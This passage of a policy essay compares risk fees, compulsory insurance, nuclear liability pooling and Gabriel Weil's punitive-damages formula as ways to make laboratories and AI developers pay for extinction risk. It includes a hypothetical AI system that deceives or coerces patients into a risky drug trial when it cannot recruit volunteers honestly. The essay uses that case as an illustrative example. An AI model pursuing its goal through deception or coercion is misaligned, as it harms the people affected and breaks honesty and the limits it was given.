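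Another possibility is a fee on risk, which at $13 million a life comes to $107 million for each one in a billion chance of extinction. If A, B and C are now laboratories, they might pay:

| Laboratory | Chance of causing extinction | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in a billion | $214 million |
| B | 3 in a billion | $321 million |
| C | 1 in a billion | $107 million |

The laboratories pay in the same proportions as the asbestos companies did under *Barker*, but nobody has to find out who caused any harm. Each laboratory pays for its own expected harm, however many others there are. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the fee would be about $1 trillion, which is high enough to be a ban in effect.

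But a fee doesn't limit the total risk. If more laboratories are willing to pay than officials expected, the total rises, and after extinction nobody can correct the mistake by raising the fee. A cap is therefore safer, although a government could also charge a fee for the risk that the cap allows. Both depend on estimates of very small probabilities.

Compulsory insurance gives an insurer a financial reason to check the estimates. But insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect to pay. Suppose a company has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that costs $1 billion and a one in a million yearly chance of causing extinction. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for accidents and nothing for extinction, although the expected loss from extinction is $107 billion. Its inspectors will look for the causes of ordinary accidents, and they will discover the extinction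 risk only if it has the same causes.

American nuclear plant owners share the cost of accidents that exceed one operator's insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each large nuclear power plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's commercial reactors, now about 95, must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. The industry's liability ends at that amount, and Congress has to decide how to pay the remaining victims.

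Because an accident at one plant costs every owner money, each has a reason to care how safely the others operate. A similar pool might encourage AI developers or virus laboratories to watch one another. But the most careful owner contributes as much as the most careless, and owners pay nothing toward losses above the limit. At $13 million a life, $16 billion covers about 1,200 deaths. The loss from extinction would be almost seven million times the fund. A pool intended to prevent extinction would have to collect money before any accident, charge more for more dangerous work, and spend the money on inspection and safety research.

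### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, the critic of the Hand formula, proposes making AI developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. A company can lose no more than it has. If an AI system killed a million people, Weil explains in Noema, the compensation would bankrupt its developer, which would therefore have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher. He would have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to account for the risk of disasters for which nobody could be compensated.

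His example, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. When it can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking a risky drug, and some of them fall ill. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its faults in a way that did limited harm. A patient who sues would receive ordinary compensation and punitive damages of

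S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. C_P is the patient's own loss, and C_T is all the compensable harm that the developer could expect the system to cause. E_P measures how far precautions against injuries like the patient's would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve such injuries also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. E_A is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

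Suppose that deploying the system created a one in a million chance of extinction, which makes N $107 billion. Suppose also that the patient lost $1 million, out of a total compensable harm of $100 million. If precautions against her kind of injury would have been of average effectiveness at preventing disaster, she receives a hundredth of N, or $1.07 billion. If they would have been twice as effective as the average, she receives $2.14 billion.

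An award of that size would be new in American law. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be more than 1,000 times. Four years later, the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that existing law severely restricts punitive damages. Existing law also requires victims to prove negligence, while Weil would hold developers liable even if they were not negligent. He was still presenting these ideas at Harvard College in February 2026, along with a proposal to require developers to carry more insurance as their systems become more capable of harm.

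Weil's formula partly addresses the objection that developers would prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk alone. If a developer halves its small accidents without making extinction less likely, C_T falls by half, so each remaining victim receives twice as much in punitive damages and the developer's expected total stays the same. That total falls only if N does. The exception, which Weil acknowledges, is that a developer that prevents every compensable accident pays no punitive damages, however large N remains.

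A developer that can go bankrupt doesn't need to go that far. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of any small accident. For it to expect to pay $107 billion, the awards after an accident would have to total $1.07 trillion. It can't pay more than $500 billion, so its expected payment is at most $50 billion. If it reduces the chance of a small accident to 1 per cent, its expected payment falls to at most $5 billion. It saves up to $45 billion by making warnings rarer, even though the chance of extinction hasn't changed.

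Weil's measure of how closely an injury is connected with the larger danger would help courts direct penalties at the right accidents, but it can't make a bankrupt company pay. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his method fails for disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents. He adds that liability has little effect on governments, and that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Liability also misses some indirect contributions to the risk. For example, a developer might publish details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading companies might then hurry and take less care. Weil thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to make the first developer pay for what followed.

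In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. His case is good for accidents a company can pay for, because the company usually knows more about its own system than a regulator does. The other side is more convincing on extinction, because a developer whose system might kill everyone without any earlier accident would owe nothing under Weil's formula, whereas a licensing authority could refuse to let the developer begin.
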